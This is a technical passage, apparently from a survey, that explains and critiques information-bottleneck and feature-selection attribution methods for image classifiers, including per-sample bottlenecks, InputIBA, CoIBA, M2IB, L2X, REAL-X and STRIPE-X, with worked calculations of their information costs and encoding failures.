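cross-entropy + β × average of D(P(Z|R)‖Q(Z)).

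### The cost of one activation

Both distributions in the bound are normal, and the KL divergence between two normal distributions has a simple formula. If d is the distance of the activation from its mean, in standard deviations, then

cost = −ln(1 − λ) + ½[(1 − λ)² + λ²d²] − ½ nats.

Take λ = 0.5 and an activation two standard deviations from its mean. The three terms are 0.693, 0.625 and −0.5, which gives 0.82 nats or 1.18 bits. If the activation is exactly at its mean, the middle term shrinks to 0.125 and the cost is 0.32 nats, or 0.46 bits. Other values of λ give these costs in bits:

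| | λ = 0 | λ = 0.25 | λ = 0.5 | λ = 0.9 | λ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at its mean | 0 | 0.10 | 0.46 | 2.61 | 5.92 |
| Two standard deviations away | 0 | 0.28 | 1.18 | 4.94 | 8.75 |

An activation at its mean still transmits information, even though mixing it with noise of the same mean leaves its expected value unchanged. At λ = 0.5 the mixture varies only half as much as pure noise, so the later layers receive more precise evidence that the feature is average. The amount of information therefore measures how precisely the later layers receive an activation, not how much the activation contributes to the class. At the same λ, the unusual activation transmits more than twice as much information as the average one, and it transmits more at every other λ above zero, so part of the pattern in a map may only show where the activations are unusual. The amount of information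 also grows without limit as λ approaches 1, because a number without noise can carry infinitely many digits.

At the setting that Schulz and colleagues prefer, the information term on ResNet-50 averaged about 0.1 per activation, which adds up to tens of thousands of bits for one image. A label from a thousand classes contains at most 9.97 bits, which confirms that the scores are not amounts of evidence. A bottleneck map counts bits about the features that the mask let through, whereas pointwise mutual information counts bits about the class. Many of the bits in the map are probably duplicates, since neighbouring activations overlap in content and the bound treats them as independent.

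The bound is loose even for a single activation that is normally distributed. With λ = 0.5 for every image, the bound averages 0.64 bits, while the true mutual information is 0.50 bits. The two differ because the mixture has only half the variance of Q.

### From one image to a map

For each image, the search starts with λ ≈ 0.993 everywhere, so the network behaves almost normally. It then adjusts the mask in ten steps, using derivatives of the combined loss. At each step the network processes ten copies of the image with different noise, for 100 runs in total. Schulz and colleagues also blur the mask slightly during the search, because some layers skip positions and the mask would otherwise develop a grid pattern.

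The method sums the final information values over the channels at each position, then enlarges the resulting coarse map to the size of the image. In a photograph of monkeys in a tree, the faces scored up to 3 bits per pixel and the tree close to zero.

The weight β determines how much information the search removes. For the earlier example of an activation two standard deviations from its mean, lowering λ from 0.5 to 0.25 removes 0.62 nats. With β = 0.1, this lowers the total loss if the cross-entropy rises by less than 0.062, so the probability of the target class may fall from 0.90 to about 0.85. With β = 1, it may fall to about 0.48. The same activation in the same image could therefore end up with 1.18 bits or 0.28 bits, depending on β. In practice β is tiny because the total information is large. Schulz and colleagues recommend 10/k, where k is the number of activations in the layer.

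Schulz and colleagues also describe a faster variant, the readout bottleneck, in which a small second network predicts the mask from feature maps at several depths of the classifier. This network learns from the whole training set which activations the classifier does not need. Once trained, it produces a mask without any search. They still recommend searching separately for each image, because this gave better results and requires only the means and variances of the activations.

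### What the guarantee covers

Schulz and colleagues claim that the network is guaranteed not to need a region with a score of zero to classify the image correctly. This is true of the network with noise added, but they acknowledge that the unmodified network may still use information from such a region.

For example, suppose a photograph shows two dogs, and the classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.95 when both are visible and 0.93 when only one is. Hiding one dog barely raises the cross-entropy and lets much less information through, so the search covers one dog in noise and gives it a score near zero, even though the unmodified network responded to both. Schulz and colleagues warn that the search may discard evidence in images with several objects of the same class, and that maps can vary slightly between runs because the noise is random. Removing one dog at a time would mislead differently,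 by giving each dog only 0.03 bits of pointwise mutual information.

The search also removes evidence against the target class. On ResNet-50 with β = 10/k, applying the masks raised accuracy from 76.0% to 98.4%, so the noise corrected the classifier's answer for more than a fifth of the images. The readout bottleneck, which doesn't see the label of the image it explains, reached only 66.0% at the same β. This suggests that the improvement comes from fitting the noise to each image's label. When the noise corrects a mistake, a region that decided the classifier's original output can score near zero. Targeting the wrongly predicted class explains the mistake better, since a map for the correct class describes a decision the classifier never made.

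At β = 100/k, accuracy fell to 42.7%, so for many images the mask had removed something necessary. The guarantee is meaningful only when the target's probability stays high under the final mask, which a user can check by running the network with that mask. This check is also better evidence than the upper bound, which holds on average over images and not necessarily for the single image a map describes.

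An activation that equals 10 in one image out of ten and 0 in the others has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 3. With λ = 0.5 throughout, the formula gives 2.08 bits for an image where the activation is 10 and 0.48 bits for one where it is 0. Using the true distribution of Z instead of the normal approximation gives about 2.76 and 0.11 bits. The formula's average is 0.64 bits and the true average is 0.37, so the upper bound holds. But the formula's score is too low for the rare image in which the feature appears. This matters because a feature that appears in few images, such as a beak, often identifies a class.

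Scores for positions in the layer also do not translate directly into scores for pixels. In VGG16, on which Schulz and colleagues also tested the method, each position in the chosen layer responds to a 60 by 60 pixel window, and neighbouring positions are 8 pixels apart, so information about one pixel can pass through about fifty positions. If one position scores zero, the pixels beneath it may still influence the output through its neighbours.

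Adding noise inside the network doesn't fully avoid the out-of-distribution problem either. The noise has a realistic size for each activation, but it is independent between activations, so it lacks the patterns that real images produce. In *From independent patches to coordinated attention*, Murphy (2026) objects that bottlenecks added after training test a network under disturbances it was not optimised for, and that this raises doubts about faithfulness.

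The choices of β and layer also affect the map. Raising β from 1/k to 100/k reduced the average information per activation by a factor of thirteen. Schulz and colleagues say that measuring in bits provides an absolute frame of reference for comparing models, images and regions. This seems reasonable for regions within one map, with the reservations above, but is much more doubtful for two models, because no setting of layer and β is equivalent for both.

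### InputIBA: a bottleneck on the pixels

In *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) found that the method breaks down when the bottleneck is placed in an early layer, although maps from early layers need less enlargement. Using a photograph of a broom, they moved the bottleneck through VGG16 towards the input. The closer it came to the pixels, the more evenly the map spread its information over the image, until the broom was no longer visible in the map. They attribute this to the normal approximation, which is reasonable in deep layers but increasingly overestimates information in early ones. The overestimate raises the penalty for keeping any activation, so the search removes useful ones too.

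InputIBA uses a deep layer to guide a search over the pixels. It first fits an ordinary bottleneck in a deep layer, then looks for an image mask, λ_G, that produces the same distribution of deep activations as the noise in that layer did. To match the distributions, it uses two competing networks. One generates masked images, and the other is trained to distinguish their deep activations from the target ones. Finally, InputIBA searches for a second pixel mask, Λ, by again minimising cross-entropy plus a penalty on information. This second mask is the attribution map, and its values are the share of each pixel that passes, from 0 to 1, rather than an amount of information in bits.

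The first pixel mask changes the cost of information in the final search. For a pixel at a distance of d standard deviations from the mean, the cost is

ln[(1 − λ_GΛ)/(1 − Λ)] + [(1 − Λ)² + d²(Λ − λ_GΛ)²] / [2(1 − λ_GΛ)²] − ½ nats.

With λ_G = 0, this is the same as the earlier formula, so the penalty for a pixel with d = 2 and Λ = 0.5 is 1.18 bits. With λ_G = 0.9, the penalty for the same pixel falls to 0.04 bits. Pixels that matter to the deep layer therefore add almost nothing to the penalty, while all others are penalized in full. This solves the problem of the vanishing broom, but it also makes the final map tend to agree with the deep bottleneck. If that bottleneck discarded one of two dogs, the full penalty applies to that dog's pixels, which makes it harder for InputIBA to restore them. Agreement between the two maps is therefore weak evidence that either is right.

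InputIBA also works on networks whose layers don't preserve position, which the original method cannot handle properly. It takes 24 seconds per image on a fast 2020 graphics card, mostly because of the extra searches.

Zhang and colleagues try to justify using mutual information for a single image by considering a small neighbourhood of slightly altered copies. They prove that minimising the cross-entropy maximises I(Y;Z) there, assuming all the copies have the same label. However, if the classifier assigns that label to every copy with certainty, the label's entropy is zero, so I(Y;Z) is zero for every mask and the theorem holds trivially. The cross-entropy remains a sensible objective because it directly measures whether the classifier still recognises the target.

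### CoIBA: one mask for many layers

*Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers* (Hong, Kim and colleagues, 2025) examines how much the choice of bottleneck layer matters in vision transformers. In one photograph, a bottleneck in an early layer highlighted a barrel, while bottlenecks in later layers highlighted the top or the bottom of some wheels. In another, early layers highlighted a person holding a racket and later layers highlighted the racket. Maps from layers further apart resembled each other less. Hong and colleagues also counted how often each layer gave the best insertion and deletion scores, and no layer stood out.

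CoIBA adds noise to a series of layers but uses the same λ for a given patch in all of them. All channels of a patch also share this λ, since channel 50 in one layer has no particular connection with channel 50 in the next. Each layer processes the noisy output of the previous one, and CoIBA then adds more noise to the result. A patch can score low only if the classifier still works with a noisy version of it at every layer in the series.

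In principle, each layer would need its own penalty weight for information. Hong and colleagues avoid this by penalizing only the information at the first bottleneck. They argue that repeated noise can only reduce the information passed from one bottleneck to the next, so the amount at the first is an upper bound on the average over all of them. This argument is flawed. Processing cannot increase the information that a layer has about the original image, but the second bottleneck can share more information with the first than the first shares with the original activations, because the first bottleneck's output contains random noise that later layers can preserve. CoIBA's claim that discarded patches are unnecessary in every layer therefore needs the same direct check as the original method, which is to test whether the model still predicts the class after the noise is added.

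Hong and colleagues' supplement reports such a check on ViT-B, a common vision transformer. With β = 1, the network still correctly classified 98.8% of the images it had got right before. It also got 88.8% of its former mistakes right, so the suppression of contrary evidence is as strong as in ResNet-50. With β = 10, it correctly classified only 15.2% of the images it had got right before. The paper recommends β = 1, but the supplement's table of settings lists 10, and copying that value would ruin most of the maps.

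CoIBA takes 0.06 seconds per map on ViT-B, about the same as a single bottleneck. It requires choosing a range of layers instead of one layer. Hong and colleagues chose layers 4 to 12 because these gave good insertion and deletion scores across several models. This is less arbitrary than picking a single layer, but it still tunes the method to a benchmark.

### Diffusion models and the signal-to-noise ratio

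Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Models for Attribution*, also put the noise on the pixels but drop the assumption that pixel values follow a normal distribution. They borrow the mixing rule of diffusion models:

z = √s x + √(1 − s) ε,

where x is a pixel value, ε is standard normal noise and s is a number between 0 and 1. The signal-to-noise ratio is γ = s/(1 − s). The squares of the two weights add up to 1, so for pixel values scaled to a variance of 1 the mixture keeps that variance. In the original bottleneck the variance falls by half at λ = 0.5.

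The method relies on a theorem by Guo, Shamai and Verdú from 2005. Suppose someone tries to recover x from its noisy version as accurately as possible. The smallest achievable average squared error, mmse(γ), determines the mutual information:

I(x;z) = ½ × the integral of mmse from 0 to γ.

The theorem holds for any distribution of x. If x is normal with variance 1, the smallest error is 1/(1 + γ), and the integral is ½ ln(1 + γ). When signal and noise are equal (γ = 1), this gives 0.35 nats, or 0.50 bits, the same as the exact value for a normal activation with λ = 0.5.

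In practice, one network learns how much noise each image pixel can take. Its loss is the classifier's cross-entropy plus β times the average of ln γ. A second network learns to predict the noise, and its errors provide the values for the integral that gives the map.

The theorem is sound, but the procedure departs from it in several ways. Mutual information falls with the signal-to-noise ratio, but not at a constant rate, although Chen and colleagues describe lowering one as equivalent to lowering the other. For a normally distributed pixel, lowering ln γ from 5 to 4 removes 0.49 nats, while lowering it from −5 to −6 removes 0.002 nats, yet the loss rewards both reductions equally.

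The published algorithm also trains the noise predictor only on the image it is explaining, whereas the theorem requires the smallest possible error over the whole distribution of images. If there is only one possible image, a perfect predictor can memorise it, so the error is zero at every noise level and the mutual information is also zero. The scores in the map must then come from what the predictor had not yet learned when training stopped.

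Finally, the integral in the algorithm runs over ln γ instead of γ. This change of variable is valid because the error in predicting the noise already includes the necessary correction. The integral should then start at minus infinity, but the published formula starts at zero, where signal and noise are equal. For a normally distributed pixel, this subtracts 0.50 bits from every score, so a pixel with γ = 0.25 gets −0.34 bits instead of 0.16. The ranking of such pixels would stay the same, but the scores contradict the claim that the algorithm computes mutual information precisely.

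Chen and colleagues found that about 2.5% of the pixel values, placed on a background of noise, were enough for the classifier to reach 90% confidence. They take this as a sign of precision. It could also mean that the search found an artificial pattern that triggers the class. Fong and colleagues allowed only smooth masks in extremal perturbation to avoid such patterns.

### Images matched with text

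OpenAI trained the CLIP model on 400 million pairs of images and captions. CLIP turns an image and a text into lists of numbers called embeddings, and a high similarity between the embeddings means the text fits the image. CLIP has no fixed list of classes, but it can work as a classifier when given a short text for each class.

Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023) adapted the bottleneck to image-text models in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*. Their method, M2IB, replaces the cross-entropy with the similarity between the embeddings of the text and the noisy image. It finds the noisiest image representation that still matches the text. Reversing the roles of image and text gives scores for the words instead. The method takes 1.2 seconds per image-text pair.

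M2IB compares every noisy activation with a standard normal distribution instead of one with the activation's own mean and variance. The user sets the noise's standard deviation separately. If it is 0.5, an activation that consists entirely of noise still scores 0.46 bits, although no information gets through. A fully blocked activation therefore scores zero only if the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

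Wang and colleagues warn that their maps are sensitive to the noise level, the layer and β. They also report that the maps sometimes cover only part of an object, such as a section of a bridge, and suggest that the model relies on a few patterns. That may be right, but the bottleneck would produce the same map if the model used the whole bridge and part of it was enough for the prediction. A smaller β enlarges the highlighted area, which fits either explanation.

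Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Narrowing Information Bottleneck Theory for Multimodal Image-Text Representations Interpretability*, raise further objections. The random noise makes results differ between runs, and changing β can change an explanation entirely. Since a KL divergence is never negative, the map cannot show evidence against a match. In one of their examples, M2IB highlighted a cat's face when the text was about a dog.

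The solution is to multiply all activations in a layer by the same λ and let the noise shrink to zero. As λ moves from 0 to 1, the method uses derivatives to accumulate each activation's contribution to the similarity. These contributions can be negative, and they add up to the total change in similarity. The results are the same every time, and there is no β to choose.

Zhu and colleagues' method works without noise because it is no longer a bottleneck but integrated gradients applied to an inner layer, with a baseline of all zeros. Without noise, nothing limits the information, and their upper bound goes to infinity as the noise vanishes, for any λ above zero. The method may well be an improvement for users, but its scores are shares of a similarity score and can't be interpreted in bits. The objections to gradient-based attribution also apply to it, including the influence of the baseline.

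### Bottlenecks built in during training

Some researchers use the same mathematics to train a new classifier instead of explaining an existing one. In *Spatial Information Bottleneck for Interpretable Visual Recognition*, Shu, Luo and Meng (2025) try to make gradient-based maps sharper. During training, their method calculates the derivatives of the class probabilities with respect to each pixel and divides the resulting map into foreground and background. An additional loss strengthens the link between derivatives and pixels in the foreground and penalises variation in the derivatives in the background.

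The new training makes the maps sharper, but it also changes the classifier. On a collection of bird photographs, it raised the accuracy of ResNet-50 from 75.6% to 78.2%. A sharp map from the new network therefore does not explain why the old one made a decision. It is also weak evidence about the new one, because the training directly rewards small derivatives in the background, and these can also occur where the output has merely levelled off.

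Murphy builds noise into the communication between patches. In a vision transformer, information moves between patches only through self-attention. Murphy uses a small network with 36 attention units and sends each unit's output through a bottleneck before adding it to a patch's vector. The training loss includes β times the total information, so the network learns to classify with limited communication, and a larger β pushes it to communicate less.

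On a set of 100 ImageNet classes, a network without communication between patches reached 69.2% accuracy, compared with 78.2% for an ordinary network. Allowing about one nat of communication for every ten patches raised accuracy by one or two percentage points, and one nat per patch added roughly two more. Without communication, the patches often disagreed widely, with more than fifty different classes as top predictions within a single image.

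This approach avoids Murphy's objection to bottlenecks added later, because the noise is part of the network's normal operation. The measured information is an upper bound on what attention passes between patches in the network as it is actually used. The approach reduces accuracy. The loss was within about one percentage point when information was not penalized, and it grew as β rose. Unlike ordinary attribution maps, the resulting maps show which patches received information from others, and a patch can be decisive for the class without receiving any.

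## Choosing the most informative pixels with a trained selector

Most of the methods described so far repeat their calculations for every image. L2X, introduced in *Learning to Explain* (Chen, Song and colleagues, 2018), instead trains a network called the selector once, on many images, and then explains each image with a single run of that network. The user fixes a number k, and the selector picks k pixels or patches in each image. Training pushes the selector towards those with the highest mutual information with the classifier's output.

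### The objective and its lower bound

Let X be the image, X_S the content of the selected pixels, and Y a class drawn from the classifier's output probabilities. L2X tries to maximise

I(X_S;Y) = H(Y) + average of log P(Y|X_S).

The selector cannot change H(Y), so only the second term matters. It is high when the selected pixels alone are enough to predict the classifier's output.

P(Y|X_S) is the average output over all images that share the selected pixels, and it can't be computed in practice. L2X replaces it with the output Q of a second network, the predictor, which receives the image with all unselected pixels set to zero. Suppose the true distribution given certain pixels is (0.8, 0.2) and the predictor outputs (0.6, 0.4). The average log probability is then −0.85 bits, instead of the −0.72 bits that the true distribution would give. The difference of 0.13 bits is the KL divergence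 between the two distributions, which is never negative. An imperfect predictor can therefore only underestimate the mutual information, so the result is a lower bound. L2X trains both networks together to raise this bound.

### Making the selection trainable

There are 211,876 ways to choose four patches out of 49. Training requires derivatives, but a small change in the selector's scores either leaves the choice unchanged or abruptly swaps one patch for another. L2X gets around this with the Gumbel-softmax trick, which replaces the choice with continuous weights. The selector gives each patch i a probability pᵢ. The method draws a random number uᵢ between 0 and 1 for each patch, computes the noise Gᵢ = −ln(−ln uᵢ), and sets the weights to

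Cᵢ = exp[(ln pᵢ + Gᵢ)/τ] / Σ exp[(ln pⱼ + Gⱼ)/τ].

With this noise, patch i gets the largest weight with probability exactly pᵢ. Lowering the temperature τ pushes the weights closer to 0 and 1. For example, suppose three patches have probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 and random numbers 0.4, 0.7 and 0.5. With τ = 1, their weights are 0.33, 0.50 and 0.17. With τ = 0.1, the value used in the paper, the weights are 0.013, 0.987 and almost zero, so the second patch is practically the only one visible.

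L2X randomly draws k sets of weights, keeps the largest weight for each patch, and multiplies the image by the result. After training, it skips the random draws and reports the k patches with the highest scores.

Chen, Song and colleagues tested L2X on a small network that distinguishes 3s from 8s with 99.7% accuracy on MNIST, a standard collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. When the network received only the four selected patches out of 49, it gave the same label as it had for the full image in 95.8% of cases. They report no figure for competing methods or for randomly chosen patches on this task, so it is hard to tell how demanding the test was.

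### INVASE and VIBI

*INVASE* (Yoon, Jordon and van der Schaar, 2019) lets the number of selected pixels vary from image to image. The selector makes a separate decision for each pixel, and the objective subtracts a penalty λ for every pixel shown. With λ = 0.1 nats, for example, showing one more pixel improves the objective only if it raises a predicted probability of 0.80 above 0.88. Instead of using continuous weights, INVASE samples random selections and makes those that score well more likely. A third network, the baseline, takes the whole image as input, and subtracting its score makes training less noisy without changing which selection is best.

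VIBI, by Bang and colleagues, applies the information bottleneck to the choice of pixels. Tan (2025), in *Causally-Informed Instance-Wise Feature Selection for Explaining Visual Classifiers*, gives the general objective of such methods as minimising

I(X;X_S) − β I(Y;X_S).

This is the same trade-off as in Schulz and colleagues' method, but β multiplies the other term, so a larger β preserves more information instead of less.

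### Encoding

Training the selector and predictor together can cause a serious failure called encoding, in which the choice of pixels reveals the class even though their content does not. For example, a dataset might contain equal numbers of cat and dog photographs whose corner pixels show only background and carry no information about the class. The selector sees the whole image, so it can learn to recognise the animal and show the top-left pixel for every cat and the bottom-right pixel for every dog. If the predictor can distinguish visible pixels from hidden ones, it learns which corner goes with which animal. It is then right every time, and the lower bound reaches its maximum of 1 bit.

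The flaw arises because the predictor receives both the content of the selected pixels and their positions, and the positions depend on the image. The lower bound therefore applies to the combined information in content and positions. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) points out that L2X's information-theoretic interpretation holds only if the predictor's output equals the class probabilities given the content of the selected pixels. The training does not ensure that they are equal.

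The positions of the selected pixels can be enough to encode the class. A single pixel in an MNIST image has 784 possible positions, and only ten are needed to encode the digit. Choosing four patches out of 49 can convey up to 17.7 bits, while telling a 3 from an 8 takes only one. However, the 95.8% agreement in Chen, Song and colleagues' test came from the original classifier, which had never been trained with the selector and so could not have learned such a code. The agreement is therefore some evidence that the four patches had useful content.

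Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that encoding can be the best solution. If the image fully determines the label and there are at least as many pixels as classes, a method that trains both networks together and penalises each visible pixel will show at most one pixel at its optimum. When they trained L2X to show a single pixel of each MNIST digit, its predictor classified 96.0% of the digits correctly. VIBI's penalty on information about the image would not discourage such a code, because a code that conveys only the class reveals very little else.

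In a subtler form of encoding, the selected pixels are relevant but the explanation omits what made them relevant. Let a, b and c be three fair coin flips. The label copies a if c = 1 and b if c = 0, with a 10% chance of error. A selector can show a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, and never show c. Because c can be inferred from the selector's choice, the predictor is right 90% of the time. Someone who looked only at the value of a would be right 70% of the time and would not learn that c mattered. Jethani and colleagues call inputs like c control flow features, and prove that joint training with a penalty on visible inputs favours leaving them out.

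### Training the predictor on random masks

REAL-X fixes this by training the predictor separately, on images in which each pixel is hidden at random with probability one half. Because these masks are unrelated to the image, the predictor can't infer the class from a mask's shape and can learn only from the visible content. The selector then looks for a small set of pixels from which this predictor can predict the class well. In the cat-and-dog example, the predictor would give each animal a probability of 50% whichever corner it saw, so the selector would gain nothing by encoding the class in its choice of corner.

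EVAL-X uses the same idea for evaluation. It trains a separate network on randomly masked images and measures how accurately that network predicts the label from the pixels a method has selected. If the network is much less accurate than the method's own predictor, this suggests encoding.

Jethani and colleagues compared REAL-X with L2X, INVASE and BASE-X on MNIST and on chest X-rays. BASE-X is a control that optimises the selector as REAL-X does but trains both networks together. Just under half of the X-rays showed an enlarged heart and the rest were normal, so guessing gives about 50% accuracy. A model that saw the full images reached 97.8% accuracy on MNIST and 78.0% on the X-rays.

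| Method | MNIST, own predictor | MNIST, EVAL-X | X-rays, own predictor | X-rays, EVAL-X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% | 75.0% | 70.3% |
| L2X | 96.0% | 11.4% | 75.0% | 54.0% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% | 74.3% | 52.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% | 74.3% | 51.7% |

The gap between REAL-X and BASE-X is the most convincing result, because the two differ mainly in how the predictor is trained. L2X's figure of 11.4% is less representative. For each method, the researchers chose the setting that showed the fewest pixels while keeping accuracy within 5% of the full model's, which for L2X was k = 1. This rule favours encoding, and a larger k might have produced more useful selections.

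EVAL-X also has a weakness when few pixels are selected. Random masking nearly always leaves between 350 and 435 of the 784 pixels visible, so EVAL-X is almost never trained on images with only one visible pixel, and such images are out of distribution for it. Jethani and colleagues compared EVAL-X with 2,048 separately trained models, one for every subset of inputs, and found only small differences. But they used artificial data with 11 inputs, where every subset appears often during training, so the check doesn't show that EVAL-X is accurate for small sets of pixels in an image.

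REAL-X has the same weakness, since its predictor is trained on the same kind of masks. *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding* (Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath, 2024) describes how a selector could exploit it. If a badly trained predictor outputs class 1 whenever it receives one particular noise input alone, and class 0 whenever it receives another alone, a selector can signal the class by choosing between the two. REAL-X also has an advantage in the table, because its predictor and EVAL-X may make similar mistakes.

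Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were sufficient to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, followed by BASE-X at 2.29, INVASE at 2.85 and L2X at 3.57. This supports the claim that REAL-X shows medically useful regions. The experiments did not test, and were not designed to test, faithfulness to a classifier, because the methods learned from the labels in the data. To explain a particular classifier, one would train them on its outputs instead.

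REAL-X selected the control flow feature in the artificial data every time, while L2X selected it in 24% to 62% of cases and INVASE in 38% to 47%, depending on the dataset. These omissions had little effect on EVAL-X accuracy. On the first dataset, it was 68.6% for REAL-X and 68.4% for L2X, although L2X had left out the control flow feature about three times in four. *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) counts a fall of 10% between a method's own accuracy and its EVAL-X accuracy as a sign of encoding. None of the methods showed a fall that large on these datasets.

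### A formal definition and a penalty

Puli and colleagues define encoding by asking whether the selector's choice reveals anything about the class beyond the values of the selected pixels. An explanation is encoding if, for some selections that occur with positive probability,

P(Y | pixel values, and the selector chose these pixels) ≠ P(Y | pixel values).

In the cat-and-dog example, knowing that the top-left pixel is grey leaves the probability of "cat" at 50%, but learning that the selector chose this pixel raises it to 100%. In the coin example, the probability that the label is 1 given a = 1 rises from 0.7 to 0.9. The definition therefore covers both useless pixels and omitted control flow features. An explanation that always shows the same pixels is never encoding, because its choice carries no information.

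Puli and colleagues use this definition to prove that only a non-encoding explanation can reach the best possible EVAL-X score. At that score, the selected values predict the label as well as the whole image does, so the choice of pixels adds no further information about the label. But a limit on the number of pixels can make this score unattainable, and an encoding explanation may then score higher than a non-encoding one. EVAL-X scores are average log probabilities. In the coin example with one input allowed, the encoding selector gets −0.44 nats, always showing a gets −0.61, and always showing c gets −0.69, the same as guessing. The encoding selector has the highest score possible with one input, so we would expect REAL-X to find it.

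Their solution, STRIPE-X, subtracts a penalty for encoding:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X score − α × average I(choice; Y | pixel values).

The mutual information measures how much the selector's choice reveals about the class once the pixel values are known, and it is zero exactly when there is no encoding. In the coin example it is 0.10 nats. With α = 20, as in the paper, the encoding selector's score falls from −0.44 to about −2.5.

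To test this on images, Puli and colleagues put together pictures from four patches. The two on the left had a colour, and the two on the right each showed a cat or a dog. If the top-left patch was blue, the upper animal determined the label, and if it was red, the lower animal did. They compared five explanations:

| Patches shown | Encoding? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the animal that determines the label | No | −0.34 | −0.38 |
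| Always the lower animal | No | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| The animal that determines the label, without the colour | Yes | −0.41 | −0.87 |
| The patch that, alone, most favours the class predicted from the whole image | Yes | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| A patch whose position gives away the label | Yes | −0.69 | −5.95 |

EVAL-X scored two of the three encoding explanations higher than always showing the lower animal. STRIPE-X scored all three below −0.69, the score for guessing. The researchers also trained REAL-X to show one patch, and on every image it selected the animal that determined the label and left out the colour, which is a control flow feature. This contradicts Jethani and colleagues' claim that REAL-X cannot predict accurately from selections that omit such features. In their experiments, REAL-X included a control flow feature because it could select several inputs.

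The proof for STRIPE-X requires a large enough α, but how large depends on the explanation, because weak encoding adds little to the penalty. With α = 20, a mutual information of 0.001 nats adds only 0.02 nats. The penalty also relies on trained networks to estimate the mutual information. If the two colours were equally common and the animals perfectly recognisable, the exact penalty for omitting the colour would be about 4.3 nats, whereas the estimate was 0.46. Poor recognition of the animals probably explains part of this gap, but the gap still suggests that less obvious encoding could go undetected.

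An explanation can also get a good STRIPE-X score without being useful. Always showing the same blank corner is non-encoding and, with an exact evaluator, would score −0.69. That is better than the score for showing the right animal without the colour, although most users would learn more from that incomplete explanation. STRIPE-X is therefore better for warning that something is missing than for ranking explanations by how informative they are.

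### Replacing mutual information with the effect of an intervention

Tan's 2025 paper, published in the journal *Entropy*, objects that mutual information can reward pixels that are merely correlated with the ones the classifier uses. It proposes choosing the region with the greatest causal influence on the output. The starting point is a measure called information flow, which describes how strongly the output depends on the content of a region when one sets the region and the rest of the image by intervention. Tan argues that for a classifier this equals the conditional mutual information

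I(X_S;Y | rest of the image),

which is the information that the region adds once the rest is known. A selector then learns to choose the k patches that maximise it, using the same Gumbel-softmax trick as L2X. Tan estimates the entropies from similarities between the images in each training batch, so the method does not need a predictor.

Replacing intervention with conditional mutual information assumes a causal graph with arrows from the pixels to the output and none between the pixels. This makes the region independent of the rest of the image, which is not true of photographs. Suppose two pixels are always identical, each black or white with equal probability, and the classifier reads only the first. Changing the first pixel while holding the second fixed would change the output, so the information flow from the first pixel to the output is 1 bit. But the second pixel already determines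 the first, so the mutual information between the first pixel and the output, conditional on the second, is zero. The method can therefore miss the pixel that causes the output, as conditional filling does when the surroundings determine a patch.

Tan's objective resists the simplest form of encoding. The entropy of the output given the whole image is fixed, so maximising the conditional mutual information means removing patches so that the rest reveals as little as possible about the class. If the selector removed one corner for cats and another for dogs, the position of the hole would reveal the class and the score would be zero. But the selector can still omit control flow features. In the coin example, removing a when c = 1 and b when c = 0 leaves the label completely uncertain, which earns the best possible score. Puli and colleagues prove that evaluations based on what the remaining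 inputs reveal also fail to detect this omission.

Tan tested the method on 14 two-class tasks with small images of digits, clothes, animals and vehicles, and reports higher accuracy than L2X, INVASE, Grad-CAM and saliency maps on all of them. Accuracy here is the share of images that the classifier labels the same way when it sees only the selected patches. The results are evidence that the method selects useful patches on simple tasks, but they do not support the claim that these patches have more causal influence. Testing that claim would require changing only the selected patches and measuring how much the output changes.

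## Sets of pixels that are enough for the decision

Researchers often check a selection of pixels by showing the classifier only those pixels. Other methods use this check to define an explanation. They look for a sufficient set of pixels, one that preserves the decision, with a stated probability, when random content replaces all the other pixels.

Wäldchen, Macdonald and colleagues (2021), in *The Computational Complexity of Understanding Binary Classifier Decisions*, define this exactly for a classifier Φ whose inputs and output are all 0 or 1. For an input x, a set S is "δ-relevant" if

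P(Φ(y) = Φ(x) | y agrees with x on S) ≥ δ,

where fair coin flips determine every value of y outside S. With δ = 0.95, the decision has to survive at least 95% of the random fillings. The whole image is always sufficient, so the task is to find a small set.

### Sufficient, necessary and highly ranked

Take a classifier that computes x1 OR (x2 AND x3), and suppose all three inputs are 1, so the output is 1.

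| Inputs kept | Probability that the output stays 1 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.625 |
| x2 | 0.75 |
| x1 | 1 |
| x2 and x3 | 1 |

If nothing is kept, the output becomes 0 only when x1 is 0 (probability 0.5) and x2 and x3 are not both 1 (probability 0.75), so it stays 1 with probability 1 − 0.375 = 0.625. At δ = 0.9 the smallest sufficient set is x1. At δ = 0.7, x2 alone is also sufficient. At δ = 0.6 the empty set is sufficient, so a low threshold can make the question trivial.

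A set of inputs is necessary if removing it, with everything else unchanged, changes the decision. The input x1 is sufficient but not necessary, because x2 and x3 together keep the output at 1 without it. The output becomes 0 only when x1 is changed together with x2 or x3. Occlusion, which hides one input at a time, would therefore give all three inputs a score of zero.

Ranking the inputs gives yet another result. Shapley values, which come from game theory, measure each input's average contribution over all possible orders of fixing the inputs. Here they are 0.208 for x1 and 0.083 each for x2 and x3. The two highest-ranked inputs would be x1 and either x2 or x3, but neither x2 nor x3 adds anything once x1 is fixed. Wäldchen and colleagues prefer sets because continuous scores have no agreed interpretation and many users apply a cut-off to them anyway, for instance to mark tumour cells.

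Logicians had already studied the strictest case, δ = 1, in which the decision must stay the same however the remaining pixels are filled in. This requirement is too strict for photographs because an attacker can often change a prediction by pasting in a small, specially designed patch. A set that guarantees the decision would therefore have to cover much of the image, even when the object is small.

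### Rate-distortion explanations

Macdonald, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *A Rate-Distortion Framework for Explaining Neural Network Decisions*, treat the search as a form of lossy compression. The rate is the number of pixels kept, and the distortion is how far the classifier's score moves when the others are random:

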